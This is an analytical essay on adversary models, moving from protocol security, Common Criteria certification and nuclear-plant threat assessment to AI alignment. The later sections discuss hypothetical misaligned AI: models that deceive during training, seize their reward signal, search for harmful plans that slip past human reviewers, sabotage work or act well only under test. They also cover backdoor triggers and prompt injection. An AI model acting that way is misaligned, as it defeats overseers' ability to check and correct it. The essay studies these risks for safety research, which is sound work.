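The attacker derives new information from what it has through a few simple operations. It can split a message into parts, join parts into a new message, and encrypt or decrypt anything for which it has the key. Suppose it intercepts a message encrypted under key K, and another that contains K encrypted under key J. It can't read either. If it later obtains J, it can decrypt the second message to get K and use K to read the first. Anything it can't derive by repeating these operations stays secret.

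Lawlor's university lecture *Assumptions about the powers of the Adversary* gives an example of an attack within these rules. An attacker records the network traffic for a $1,000 deposit at a cash machine and sends it to the bank again several times. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read the message. Checking that the message is genuine doesn't prevent it either, because each copy is identical to the genuine original. The usual remedy is for each message to include a nonce, a value the sender uses only once, so the bank can reject repeats.

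A list of known attacks can only include attacks that somebody has already thought of. A designer working from one could add the nonce to prevent replay and still miss an attacker who holds back the deposit message until the next day, or who combines part of it with part of someone else's. In the Dolev–Yao model, all of these attacks are sequences of the same few moves. A proof that no sequence of those moves breaks the protocol therefore rules out every such attack, including ones nobody has thought of.

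Software can do much of this work. Reaz and Wunder use the Tamarin Prover, which takes a description of a protocol and a property the protocol should have, such as keeping a key secret. It tries to prove that the property holds against the Dolev–Yao attacker, and if it finds a counterexample, it prints the attack step by step. A person may need to guide the proof for more complex protocols.

Do and colleagues mention the criticism that such an attacker is too strong to be realistic. This is less of a problem when the proof succeeds, because a protocol that is safe from someone who controls the entire network is also safe from someone who controls one wireless router in a café, as long as that person has no powers that the model leaves out. When the proof fails, the attack that Tamarin finds may need more control than any real attacker has, and the designer must decide whether to add a defence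 that may be unnecessary.

In other respects the Dolev–Yao attacker is too weak. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, invent a protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which a user sends her secret key over the network one bit at a time. Anyone who intercepts the messages and knows the protocol learns the key. The usual Dolev–Yao analysis can't show this because it doesn't represent what the attacker infers from knowing how the protocol works. It also can't easily represent lucky guesses, and it doesn't cover side channels such as a device's power consumption. The analyst still has to say whether the attacker may take part as an ordinary user, a question that Gavin Lowe made famous with an attack in 1995.

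Letting the attacker know everything that follows logically from what it has seen would make it far too strong. The factors of a number follow logically from the number, but nobody can compute them in a reasonable time when the number is large enough, and some encryption depends on that. Halpern and Pucella instead give the attacker an algorithm for working out what it knows. One algorithm reproduces the Dolev–Yao attacker, and others can guess keys or recognise that a user is sending her key bit by bit. A designer who specifies what an attacker knows therefore also has to specify what it can compute.

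### Putting a price on an attack

The Dolev–Yao attacker can make an unlimited number of moves, but some systems can't be defended against an attacker without limits. If computers in a network make decisions by voting, for example, no voting rule will protect them from an attacker who controls all of them, so the designer has to assume a limit on how many the attacker controls.

Mahe and colleagues do this with a budget in their simulated attacks on Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software for a restricted group of participants. If the attacker may take over two machines in one protocol and one in another, its budget is (2, 1). Taking over a machine in the first protocol subtracts (1, 0), leaving (1, 1). Further interference with the same machine in that protocol doesn't reduce the budget, since the attacker already controls it.

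A designer's assumptions about the network also limit the attacker's moves. If every message must arrive within a time Δ, the attacker can add a delay δ to a message that normally takes time t only if t + δ < Δ. If the designer assumes no deadline, the attacker can delay messages for as long as it wants.

The simulated attacker treated some of the system's clients unfairly while staying within the limits the protocols can tolerate, so tolerating a certain number of faulty machines doesn't guarantee fairness. A designer who gets the attacker's budget right can still miss an attack by leaving out one of the attacker's goals.

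The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a graded way of limiting attackers. Evaluators score each attack they find by how difficult it is. Under version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual, they add up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. Take an invented attack on an encrypted storage box in a company's server room, which lets the attacker read the files:

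| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks to find the flaw and use it | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents | 0 |
| Access | A week with the box | 4 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

A total of 10 to 13 means the attack requires an attacker with "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", and 20 to 24 "high". The box passes despite the flaw if it only has to resist enhanced-basic attackers, but fails if it has to resist moderate ones. Whoever writes the security requirements sets the required level, much as a state authority does in nuclear security.

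This makes it much easier to decide whether a given attack counts, though the evaluators still have to estimate the inputs. If they thought the expert would need less than two weeks, they would give time 2 points instead of 4, the total would fall to 12, and the box would fail at both levels.

The points for knowledge also depart from Kerckhoffs's principle. Suppose finding the flaw requires design documents that only certain teams at the manufacturer can see. This adds 7 points, bringing the total to 21, and the box passes even if it has to resist moderate attackers. If someone later publishes the documents, the total returns to 14 and the box should no longer pass. The higher score may well be a fair estimate of how hard the attack is today, but the buyer relies on the manufacturer to keep its documents secret.

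### A certificate for a friendly network

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate. Microsoft (2002) presented it as "independent, standard validation" of the system's security features. Mike Nash, who ran the company's security business, said in an interview published by Microsoft that the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system yet.

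A certificate of this kind has two parts. A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for a type of product, and an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how much confidence a buyer can have that the product meets them. Shapiro explains in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* why the level is useless without the profile. For example, a customer may need a program that always paints the screen black, but a program that very reliably paints it red could still be certified at EAL4.

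Windows 2000 received EAL4 certification for meeting NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which covers systems whose users are "non-hostile and well-managed". The profile offers protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", and NSA wrote that it is not for cases that need protection against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people.

The profile has no list of threats, because NSA derived its security objectives from an organisation's policies, such as the rule that only authorised people may use the system. A reader has to infer the attacker from the profile's assumptions. It assumes that administrators are competent, careful and not hostile, that users cooperate, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy. As The Register (2002) pointed out, the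 certified set-up for Windows 2000 included this last assumption. Hardly any computer connected to the internet could satisfy it.

Shapiro, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, summarised the profile as advice: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He added that users shouldn't install software unless they trust its developer completely. In fairness to Microsoft, he also wrote that this was then the most complete standardised profile for operating systems. He said commercial Unix-style systems such as Linux were no better, though they were harder to penetrate.

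The profile's age helps explain why it assumes a weak attacker. NSA based it on a class of requirements that the US Department of Defense had published in 1985. The profile described the risk to the protected data as "moderate", which Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, advised people to read as "low". He explained that "moderate" had become the preferred term for this level when computers were not routinely connected to the internet.

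Shapiro was less fair about the evaluation itself. He compared EAL4 to an audit in which the auditor confirms that the paperwork exists but never checks the numbers, and he wrote that evaluators didn't have to examine the software at all. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from NIAP, the US government body that oversees such evaluations, says the evaluators ran the entire automated test suite on five configurations of the system and added tests of their own. But they were testing against the profile's requirements, which didn't include resisting determined attackers.

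The official documents don't quite agree on who the attacker is. NSA assumed that users cooperate, but NIAP reported that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to get around the controls. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* explains that a separate document, the security target, added specific threats that the profile lacked. The contractor SAIC prepared that document, *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), for Microsoft and also carried out the evaluation. The evaluation therefore covered somewhat more than the profile, but NIAP still expected customers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment", with the whole network under one management.

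Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed with Shapiro's general idea but complained that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. They do, and Nash's remark about real-world scenarios probably made this worse. The profile assumed a much weaker attacker than the ones most buyers had to worry about, so an intruder could break into a Windows 2000 machine over the internet without contradicting the certificate. The profile was clear enough that a buyer could have learned this from its opening overview.

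### Writing a model without a consensus

In the LOCKSS system, computers at different libraries compare their copies of journals and repair damaged ones. About 50 libraries were testing it, but the first version of its protocol turned out to be vulnerable to various attacks. When Rosenthal and colleagues redesigned the protocol, they found no suitable assessment of what an attacker on the internet can do, so they wrote their own.

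They borrowed a distinction from military intelligence between an enemy's capabilities and its intentions. The capabilities they gave the attacker include practically unlimited computing power and an unlimited number of false identities, with anything it learns through one identity instantly available to all the others. It can also eavesdrop, forge messages, exploit flaws that many computers share, and discover secrets.

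Each of their five intentions defines success differently for the attacker. A stealth attacker wants to damage the stored material before anyone notices. A nuisance attacker does no damage but keeps setting off alarms, perhaps so that administrators will switch them off. An attrition attacker wants to stop the system from working long enough to hurt the library. A thief takes information or services, and a spy wants to know who is reading what. A system can do well against one of these attackers and badly against another, since a spy, for example, may succeed without changing any files.

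Rosenthal and colleagues based their numbers on recent computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The Code Red worm had infected more than 350,000 computers, and at least a third of them were still infected a month later. The designers assumed a worm three times as large, with most of the infection lasting four days and a tenth of it remaining after three months. This gave them an attacker who can:

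- use 1,000,000 computers for 100 hours
- use 100,000 computers for 100 days
- hide behind 1,000,000 internet addresses
- eavesdrop on 10 percent of the computers in the system, and forge their messages, for 100 days
- break 100 well-chosen DES keys.

They knew that a real attacker would have a harder time, because other criminals would be competing for the same infected machines and it is difficult to pass information quickly among so many computers. In each case, they wrote that the designer has to assume the attacker overcomes the difficulty. This made their model conservative, meaning that the attacker in it is at least as dangerous as the one they expected.

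Some of their evidence was weak. Besides measurements of several worms, they cited rumours that someone was renting out 450,000 compromised computers and that pornographic websites were getting their customers to solve CAPTCHAs. They offered the result as a step towards a specification that others could reuse, and invited discussion of alternatives. Because they gave their numbers and sources, a critic who thought a million computers was too many could replace that figure and see which conclusions changed. Shah had no comparable way to challenge Christiano's judgment about when a story is plausible enough.

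Rosenthal and colleagues concluded from this model that a system would need at least four independent versions of its software, assigned to computers at random. Systems of this kind can't survive for long once more than about a third of their computers are faulty or hostile. If every library ran the same software, one flaw could expose all of them. With three versions in equal use, a flaw in one would expose a third, which leaves no margin.

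They also concluded that nobody could afford to test a system against such an attacker, or even simulate an attack of that size, and that a design meant to survive one unharmed would probably fail. They recommended limiting how fast the system can act and how quickly it admits new members, so that an attack takes long enough for people to intervene before the failure is total.

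## Deciding how pessimistic the assumptions should be

Rosenthal and colleagues planned for a worm three times as large as Code Red, but nothing in their measurements ruled out planning for one ten times as large. Alignment researchers often avoid choosing a number by assuming that things go as badly as they can. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) lists six reasons for doing this, which Shlegeris thinks people often confuse. The differences matter when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, because each reason supports a different reply, and in some of those replies the researcher concedes that the scenario is unlikely.

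### When something is choosing against you

One reason to assume the worst is that something is optimizing against you, meaning it searches for the outcome you are trying to prevent. In Shlegeris's example, a misaligned AI proposes actions and a team of ten smart people looks for hidden tricks in them. He expects the AI to come up with something bad that they miss.

Suppose one plan in a million is harmful and would still pass review. If plans come up at random, reviewers who approve 1,000 of them have about a 0.1 percent chance of letting a harmful one through. But if a misaligned model can search all the plans and identify a harmful one that would pass, it will submit that one. The chance of harm is then close to 100 percent, even though the plans and reviewers are the same.

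A real attacker can't consider every possible plan. If it examines n plans picked at random and submits a harmful one whenever it finds one that would pass review, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of plans that are harmful and would pass. The last column below shows the effect of reviewers becoming a hundred times better at catching these plans.

| Plans the attacker considers | One in a million would work | One in 100 million would work |
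|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 99.995% |

Better review helps a great deal against an attacker who can consider 10 million plans, but hardly at all against one who can consider a billion. A capable planner would also work out what the reviewers look for and use that to choose its plans, so it would need to consider far fewer than if it picked them at random.

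If a critic says that a harmful plan is far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is unusual among all possible plans, but add that a powerful process is selecting for plans like it. Pointing out that such plans are rare is therefore not enough. The critic has to argue that nothing is selecting against the developers, that harmful plans don't exist, or that they are too hard for the attacker to find.

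In *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from more than twenty years of software failures, a professional security tester describes examining one organisation's systems every year and finding the same flaw in the same web form. After each report, the developers wrote a more complicated filter to block the attack it described, and the tester got past the filter the next year with a new attack. The developers could have removed the flaw itself by changing how the site encoded its output.

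### What the training process selects for

Another reason for pessimism is that most of the possible outcomes may be bad, even if nothing selects for the bad ones. Shlegeris cites an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that more paths lead to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score, not to produce a model that will kill its developers. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving.

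This makes partial progress much more valuable. Imagine 100 equally likely results of training, of which 50 are misaligned, and a new technique that removes 45 of the misaligned ones. The risk falls from 50 percent to 5 in 55, or about 9 percent. Now imagine that training has already produced a misaligned model that can get through the remaining tests in 50 ways. If the developers block 45 of them, it uses one of the other five. Shlegeris thinks that the developers then "haven't made much progress at all".

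It also changes what someone proposing a failure scenario has to show. Suppose one possible model in a million could pass every test and then kill everyone. That possibility alone settles very little, because the model can do harm only if someone trains it, so what matters is how likely training is to produce it. When a critic calls this kind of scenario far-fetched, the proper reply is to deny that and argue about the distribution of outcomes, where evidence from existing models is relevant.

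But training is still a search, and a search can make rare outcomes common even when nobody has aimed it at them. *Optimization Amplifies*, the essay by Scott Garrabrant that Shlegeris links to, makes this point about all optimization, adversarial or not. Take a million plans again, and suppose that human raters would give the harmless ones at most 90 points and the single harmful one 100, because it fakes the camera images. A random draw finds the harmful plan one time in a million, but a program that picks the highest-rated plan finds it every time, even though it wasn't designed to look for harm. This is what happens in Christiano's story about the cameras.

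A system's design affects how pessimistic its developers should be. An alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that an AI motivated to find the plans a grader rates most highly is searching for inputs that fool the grader, even if its training went exactly as intended. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, makes a similar argument about a helper model that supervises a main model. The main model is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, and less likely if its training goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for instance when the helper is only a tool for inspecting the main model's internals.

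Gradient descent selects for whatever scores well, even though Shlegeris is right that it isn't an enemy. If misaligned models score better than aligned ones, their rarity doesn't protect us much.

### Planning for a case you don't expect

Mary Phuong, who commented on Shlegeris's draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. A person can reasonably work on a scenario without believing it will happen.

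Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Shlegeris imagines someone objecting that this is unrealistically pessimistic. The cryptographer agrees that usually nobody is listening, but finds the simple, pessimistic assumption convenient because, as with the Dolev–Yao attacker, a method that survives it also works in easier cases. Similarly, researchers developing one method of adversarial training assume that they have no tools for reading a model's internals. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't rely on them.

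Researchers can then agree that an assumption is far-fetched and keep working with it, as long as nobody has shown that it makes the problem impossible. An assumption can easily do that, as in the example where the attacker owns all the voting computers. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay expected most worst-case assumptions about machine learning to make the problem impossible too.

A different reason for working on unlikely cases is that effort may do more good there. Shlegeris suggests modelling humanity's chance of success as a logistic function of how far alignment research has progressed relative to the difficulty of the problem:

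P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The slope of this curve is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 percent and about 0.01 when it is 1 or 99 percent. A little extra progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle as at either end. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that the problem is easy, in which case the chance of doom is 1 percent, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is harder, in which case the chance of doom is 50 percent. Preparing for the harder case is still worth nearly three times as much as preparing for the easy one, since 0.1 × 0.25 is 0.025 and 0.9 × 0.0099 is about 0.009.

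This argument favours pessimism only for people who are already fairly optimistic. By the same arithmetic, someone who thinks doom is 99 percent likely should work on worlds that are better than expected.

Shlegeris also points out that many unlikely failures add up. He doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to poison an AI's training data by joining the people who label it, but he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 percent. A person can admit that such a scenario probably won't happen and still think preventing it is worth some people's time.

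The last reason on the list comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that people's plans are generally too optimistic. Shlegeris doesn't reply to this point. The point seems to support adding a margin of safety to any estimate, as Rosenthal and colleagues did with their worm, but it can't be used to decide which scenario to worry about.

One reviewer complained that the essay just lists replies to challenges and doesn't explain any deep differences between the arguments. This seems too harsh, because the replies show what evidence would change each person's mind, which is usually missing when two people argue about whether a story is plausible.

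### Yudkowsky's case for a security mindset

Most of the worst-case thinking in alignment goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who borrowed the term "security mindset" from computer security. Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset*, illustrates it with an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address on the card. He says good security professionals can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it.

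In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky has a security professional called Coral explain that the security mindset has two parts. The easier part is ordinary paranoia, or imagining what an adversary might try. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she accepts that someone with ordinary paranoia might secure a simple system by looking up the usual defences. She worries much more about a system so new that its builders must invent their own best practices.

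Yudkowsky applies this to AI in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, since an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, though he calls that a large "if". He still thinks designers should presume that their next idea will fail, for three reasons. First, an AI optimizes powerfully for its own goal, so predicting what it will do means claiming that every other option scores lower on that goal. Second, most earlier safety proposals have turned out to be incomplete. Third, nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI, so designers lack the practice that engineers have with bridges.

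Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined its makers controlling the signal and using it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal. Because Hutter had specified the design formally, nobody could answer that he hadn't meant it that way. Yudkowsky contrasts this with proposals in ordinary language, where the argument tends to end with each side simply contradicting the other.

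Yudkowsky also wants designers to treat exotic failures as serious bugs. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and began receiving the replies and returned messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever sender could have foreseen this, but Yudkowsky prefers that senders fix such oddities even when they can't foresee the harm. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however exotic.

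Yudkowsky argues that a bizarre failure counts against a design even if the bizarre situation never arises, because the failure shows that the algorithm is the wrong one. This claim is somewhat stronger than any of Shlegeris's six reasons.

### Does the analogy with security hold?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who estimates the chance of doom at about 5 percent, doubts that intuitions from computer security predict what works in alignment. He argues that machine learning is a strange field of its own. Researchers can swap nearby layers of a neural network and lose little performance, and doubling a model's size without changing anything else usually causes no problems. By contrast, swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security flaw.

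He also rejects the idea that an aligned system must withstand every possible input. He thinks some inputs, such as extreme pain or starvation, would make even a very moral person behave badly, and he doesn't conclude from this that all humans are misaligned. He cares more about whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations. This is a good objection to treating every exotic failure as proof of a bad design, but it isn't very reassuring if someone else can choose the inputs.

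Pope's strongest argument is that attackers adapt to defeat security measures, but gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat alignment techniques. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, while an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time is, he says, close to a full solution. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but an AI that might exist in the future can't sabotage today's research.

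A commenter replied that the intelligence in AI is inside the system, and asked whether techniques that work on a system that isn't thinking about them will still work once it is. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" and that security mindset would then be appropriate, but the two disagreed about how much care it takes to avoid producing a misaligned AI. The commenter thought that few training objectives would produce an aligned AI, so people already need security mindset when choosing the objective.

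The two views are closer than they sound, and much depends on what the 99 percent refers to. If it means 99 percent of training runs, Pope is right that no attacker lowers the figure, though a developer who trained 100 models independently would still have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one that is misaligned. If it means that a finished model behaves well on 99 percent of inputs, the figure provides little assurance once the model or its users can search for the remaining 1 percent.

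Yudkowsky's critics object to other analogies besides security. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that his book with Nate Soares relies on parables and vague theoretical arguments where readers would expect evidence.

### Builder and Breaker

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks a game called Builder/Breaker is a good way to understand Yudkowsky's security mindset. In the game, which comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an imaginary Builder proposes a method and an imaginary Breaker looks for a counterexample. It resembles Christiano's loop, but with two people sharing the work. The ELK report uses the game for worst-case reasoning, so the Breaker may use any counterexample, however improbable.

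In Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the two players cooperate. The Builder tries to argue for safety from clearly stated assumptions that are as few and as plausible as possible. The Breaker looks for implausible assumptions and for gaps between the assumptions and the conclusion. Demski suggests measuring a plan's safety margin by how many assumptions can fail before the argument does. For example, if three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold.

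Outsiders can easily mistake the Breaker's objections for predictions. When alignment researchers ask "What if the agent wireheads?", meaning that it seizes control of its own reward signal, they may not expect it to. They are pointing out that the reward signal can't rule it out. Demski says that if somebody proposed a plan that depended on wireheading, the Breaker would ask what happens if the agent doesn't.

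TurnTrout objected that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. His example was a network trained on recorded data and then rewarded for approaching a diamond. He conjectured that the network wouldn't yet have a detailed model of its own training, so early rewards might lead it to value diamonds rather than the reward. Whether this works depends on details that people can investigate. In his experience, though, a Breaker points out that the agent might learn to pursue the reward, and everyone concludes that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) is hopeless instead of asking which training settings make the danger real.

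Demski answered that the Builder may respond with that kind of argument, and can run the experiment if an assumption is testable. The game also works with probabilities. Suppose a Builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the Breaker objects that they could all come up tails. The players should work out how likely that is. With ten coins, the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, they can ignore it. Demski added that one improbable counterexample may suggest many others like it, which together are too probable to dismiss.

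TurnTrout accepted that his complaint was about the game as he had seen people play it, not the ideal version. He and Demski still disagreed about how much experiments can settle. Demski doubts that observations of today's systems generalise to highly capable ones, and compares relying on them to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill by checking only the near side.

Demski's version improves on asking whether a story is plausible, because a Builder who thinks a counterexample is unlikely has to write down the assumption that makes it unlikely. But the coin calculation only works if the coins fall by chance. If a misaligned model can control how they fall, adding more coins doesn't help, so the Builder also has to say whether anything is controlling the outcome.

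### The attackers a nuclear plant must defend against

Even a Builder and a Breaker who agree on a probability may disagree about whether it is low enough. For nuclear power plants in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides. Nobody expects the private guards who protect the plants to hold off an army, so the NRC writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attack that plants must be able to defend against. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and whether an insider helps them, but the details are secret.

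The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, studied how the NRC revised this document in April 2003, after the September 11 attacks. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains that the design basis threat doesn't describe the largest possible attack. It leaves out attacks from the air, for example. A 1967 rule also excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". According to NRC officials, the rule was about a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant.

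The NRC's threat analysts began with intelligence reports. They considered which groups had used a given weapon, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the nuclear industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the draft | Some of the industry's objections | What the NRC did |
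|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Improbable at that size, and some sites lacked the land for barriers far enough away | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
| Certain weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards | The analysts removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
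| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | The analysts kept it, but the commissioners said that screening employees could reduce the likelihood |

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" and didn't find that the industry had dictated the changes. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. But to save time, the NRC had the same analysts assess the threat while listening to the industry's objections. GAO concluded that this created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. Brian, speaking for a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

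The commissioners' decision to remove the two weapons is harder to explain from the intelligence. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States. The other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the commission's changes gave no reason for removing them. One commissioner wrote that they were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.

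GAO accepted that the commissioners could take this into account, but objected that they had no written criteria for what is reasonable, not even on whether to consider cost. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, though GAO presumably recommended the criteria in order to limit that discretion.

### How dangerous, and how much can we afford?

The NRC commissioners had to decide both how dangerous the attacker is and what the plants can afford to resist, and they gave both answers in one list. If a weapon is missing from the list, a reader can't tell whether they left it out because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because stopping it would cost too much. The Department of Energy, which protects its own comparable facilities and used similar intelligence on some points, included weapons that the NRC left out.

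One commissioner proposed keeping the two answers separate by retaining the larger vehicle bomb from the earlier draft and exempting sites that didn't have enough land to protect against it. The list would then have recorded the analysts' original estimate of the danger, and the exemptions would have shown which plants weren't protected against a bomb of that size. The majority voted for the smaller bomb.

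GAO later reported that the NRC had made part of the separation GAO wanted. The threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with industry comments, which another branch evaluates first. Meanwhile, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the Energy Policy Act of 2005 had required the NRC to consider 12 factors when revising the assumed threat, including large explosives and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates.

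Accepting a known risk can be sensible when the defence costs too much. A former security consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, described how companies lose some money to fraud every year and decline the elaborate precautions their experts want. The losses are a tiny part of their costs, and they don't expect fraudsters to become a hundred times more successful overnight. They can also check their accounts each year to see whether the losses are still small.

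Alignment researchers should also keep the two questions apart. Someone who dismisses a failure scenario may think it won't happen or that no practical method could survive it, and only the first is a reason to believe that a proposed method is safe. Unlike a company with a fraud problem, AI developers may not see a small loss before a fatal one. Demski compares them to someone with no training who has one day to design a bridge that won't fall down. That person's best option is probably to deliver no design.

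## Treating the AI model itself as the attacker

The NRC's adversary model for nuclear plants describes terrorists who attack from outside, perhaps with help from an employee. Anyone writing an adversary model for AI must decide whether the attacker is a person who misuses the AI model, a person who tampered with it, or the model itself, which is a choice the NRC never faced. Researchers have written rules for each case, and a failure scenario that counts under one set may not count under another.

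### A security game with switches

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) follow cryptographers' methods most closely. They found it hard to compare proposals for restricting what AI agents may do because the proposals shared no formal definitions, so they wrote a security game for AI systems in general.

The system in their game works in two phases. During learning, developers collect data and train a model on it, possibly over several rounds. During inference, the model receives a prompt from the user together with a context, such as the developer's instructions or an email that the system has fetched, and produces a result. The attacker always chooses the prompt, and four switches determine what else it can do:

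- `see_model`: the attacker can examine the trained model, including its internal numbers.
- `inject_learn`: it can change the training data.
- `inject_infer`: it can choose the context.
- `black_box`: it can try out the finished model before settling on a prompt.

A person attacking a model that anyone can download has `see_model`, while a customer who can only send questions to a company's server has `black_box`. Someone who plants instructions in an email for an AI agent to read has `inject_infer`.

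The attacker wins if the result breaks a rule, φ, that requires the system to be correct, useful and harmless. A second rule, ψ, excludes trivial wins like those that bothered Rogaway. For example, if an attacker trains a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can, the wrong answer doesn't count as a win.

Models also make mistakes without anyone's help, so Villa and colleagues subtract the ordinary failure rate from the attacker's score:

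advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Here p is the system's guaranteed probability of producing an acceptable result when nobody interferes. If the system fails 3 percent of the time without an attack and 10 percent of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 0.07.

Writing the rules down exposed at least one conflict between protecting training data and learning from it. In a common definition of privacy for training data, the attacker supplies every item except the last, offers two candidates for that one, and has to guess from the trained model which one the developer used. Villa and colleagues argue that a classifier that met this definition couldn't tell cats from dogs, because no single picture could noticeably affect what it learned. They conclude that developers have to identify what is confidential and protect only that.

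Nobody can determine who wins their game, though, because it has nothing like the secret bit that decides the encryption games. They state that no program can compute φ, and one of their examples shows why. An assistant asked about the next meeting replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

The game also leaves out misalignment. A misaligned model that sabotages its own work doesn't count as an attacker, because Villa and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself". If no outsider has interfered with the data, the model or the context, they treat a harmful result as a safety problem and attribute it to the model's "inabilities".

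Suppose the 3 percent of failures in the example above are deliberate sabotage. The formula for advantage subtracts them as part of the ordinary failure rate. If a model sabotages everything, p = 0, so no attacker can make it any worse and the system counts as perfectly secure. Such a system would fail the separate requirement of completeness, defined as giving acceptable results when nobody interferes. But a developer who estimates p by testing will overestimate it if the model behaves well only during tests, and the game has no player who would deliberately behave that way.

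### The backdoor game

Christiano, whose failure stories started this argument, later helped turn one of them, deceptive alignment, into a game. In deceptive alignment, an AI cooperates while it detects subtle signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this by analogy with backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers.

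In the game, a "model" is just a function that takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. The players agree on a class of permitted functions, and the attacker knows the defender's detection method, much as Kerckhoffs would have wanted. Then they play:

1. The attacker picks an original function f from the class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. The referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
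3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f* from the class. This function must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender has to work out which pair it received.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can also test it on random inputs. A class of functions is defendable if some detection method lets the defender win with high probability against every attacker, compared with half the time for blind guessing.

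Unlike the game with switches, this game doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer was harmful, because the referee knows from the coin toss which pair the defender received.

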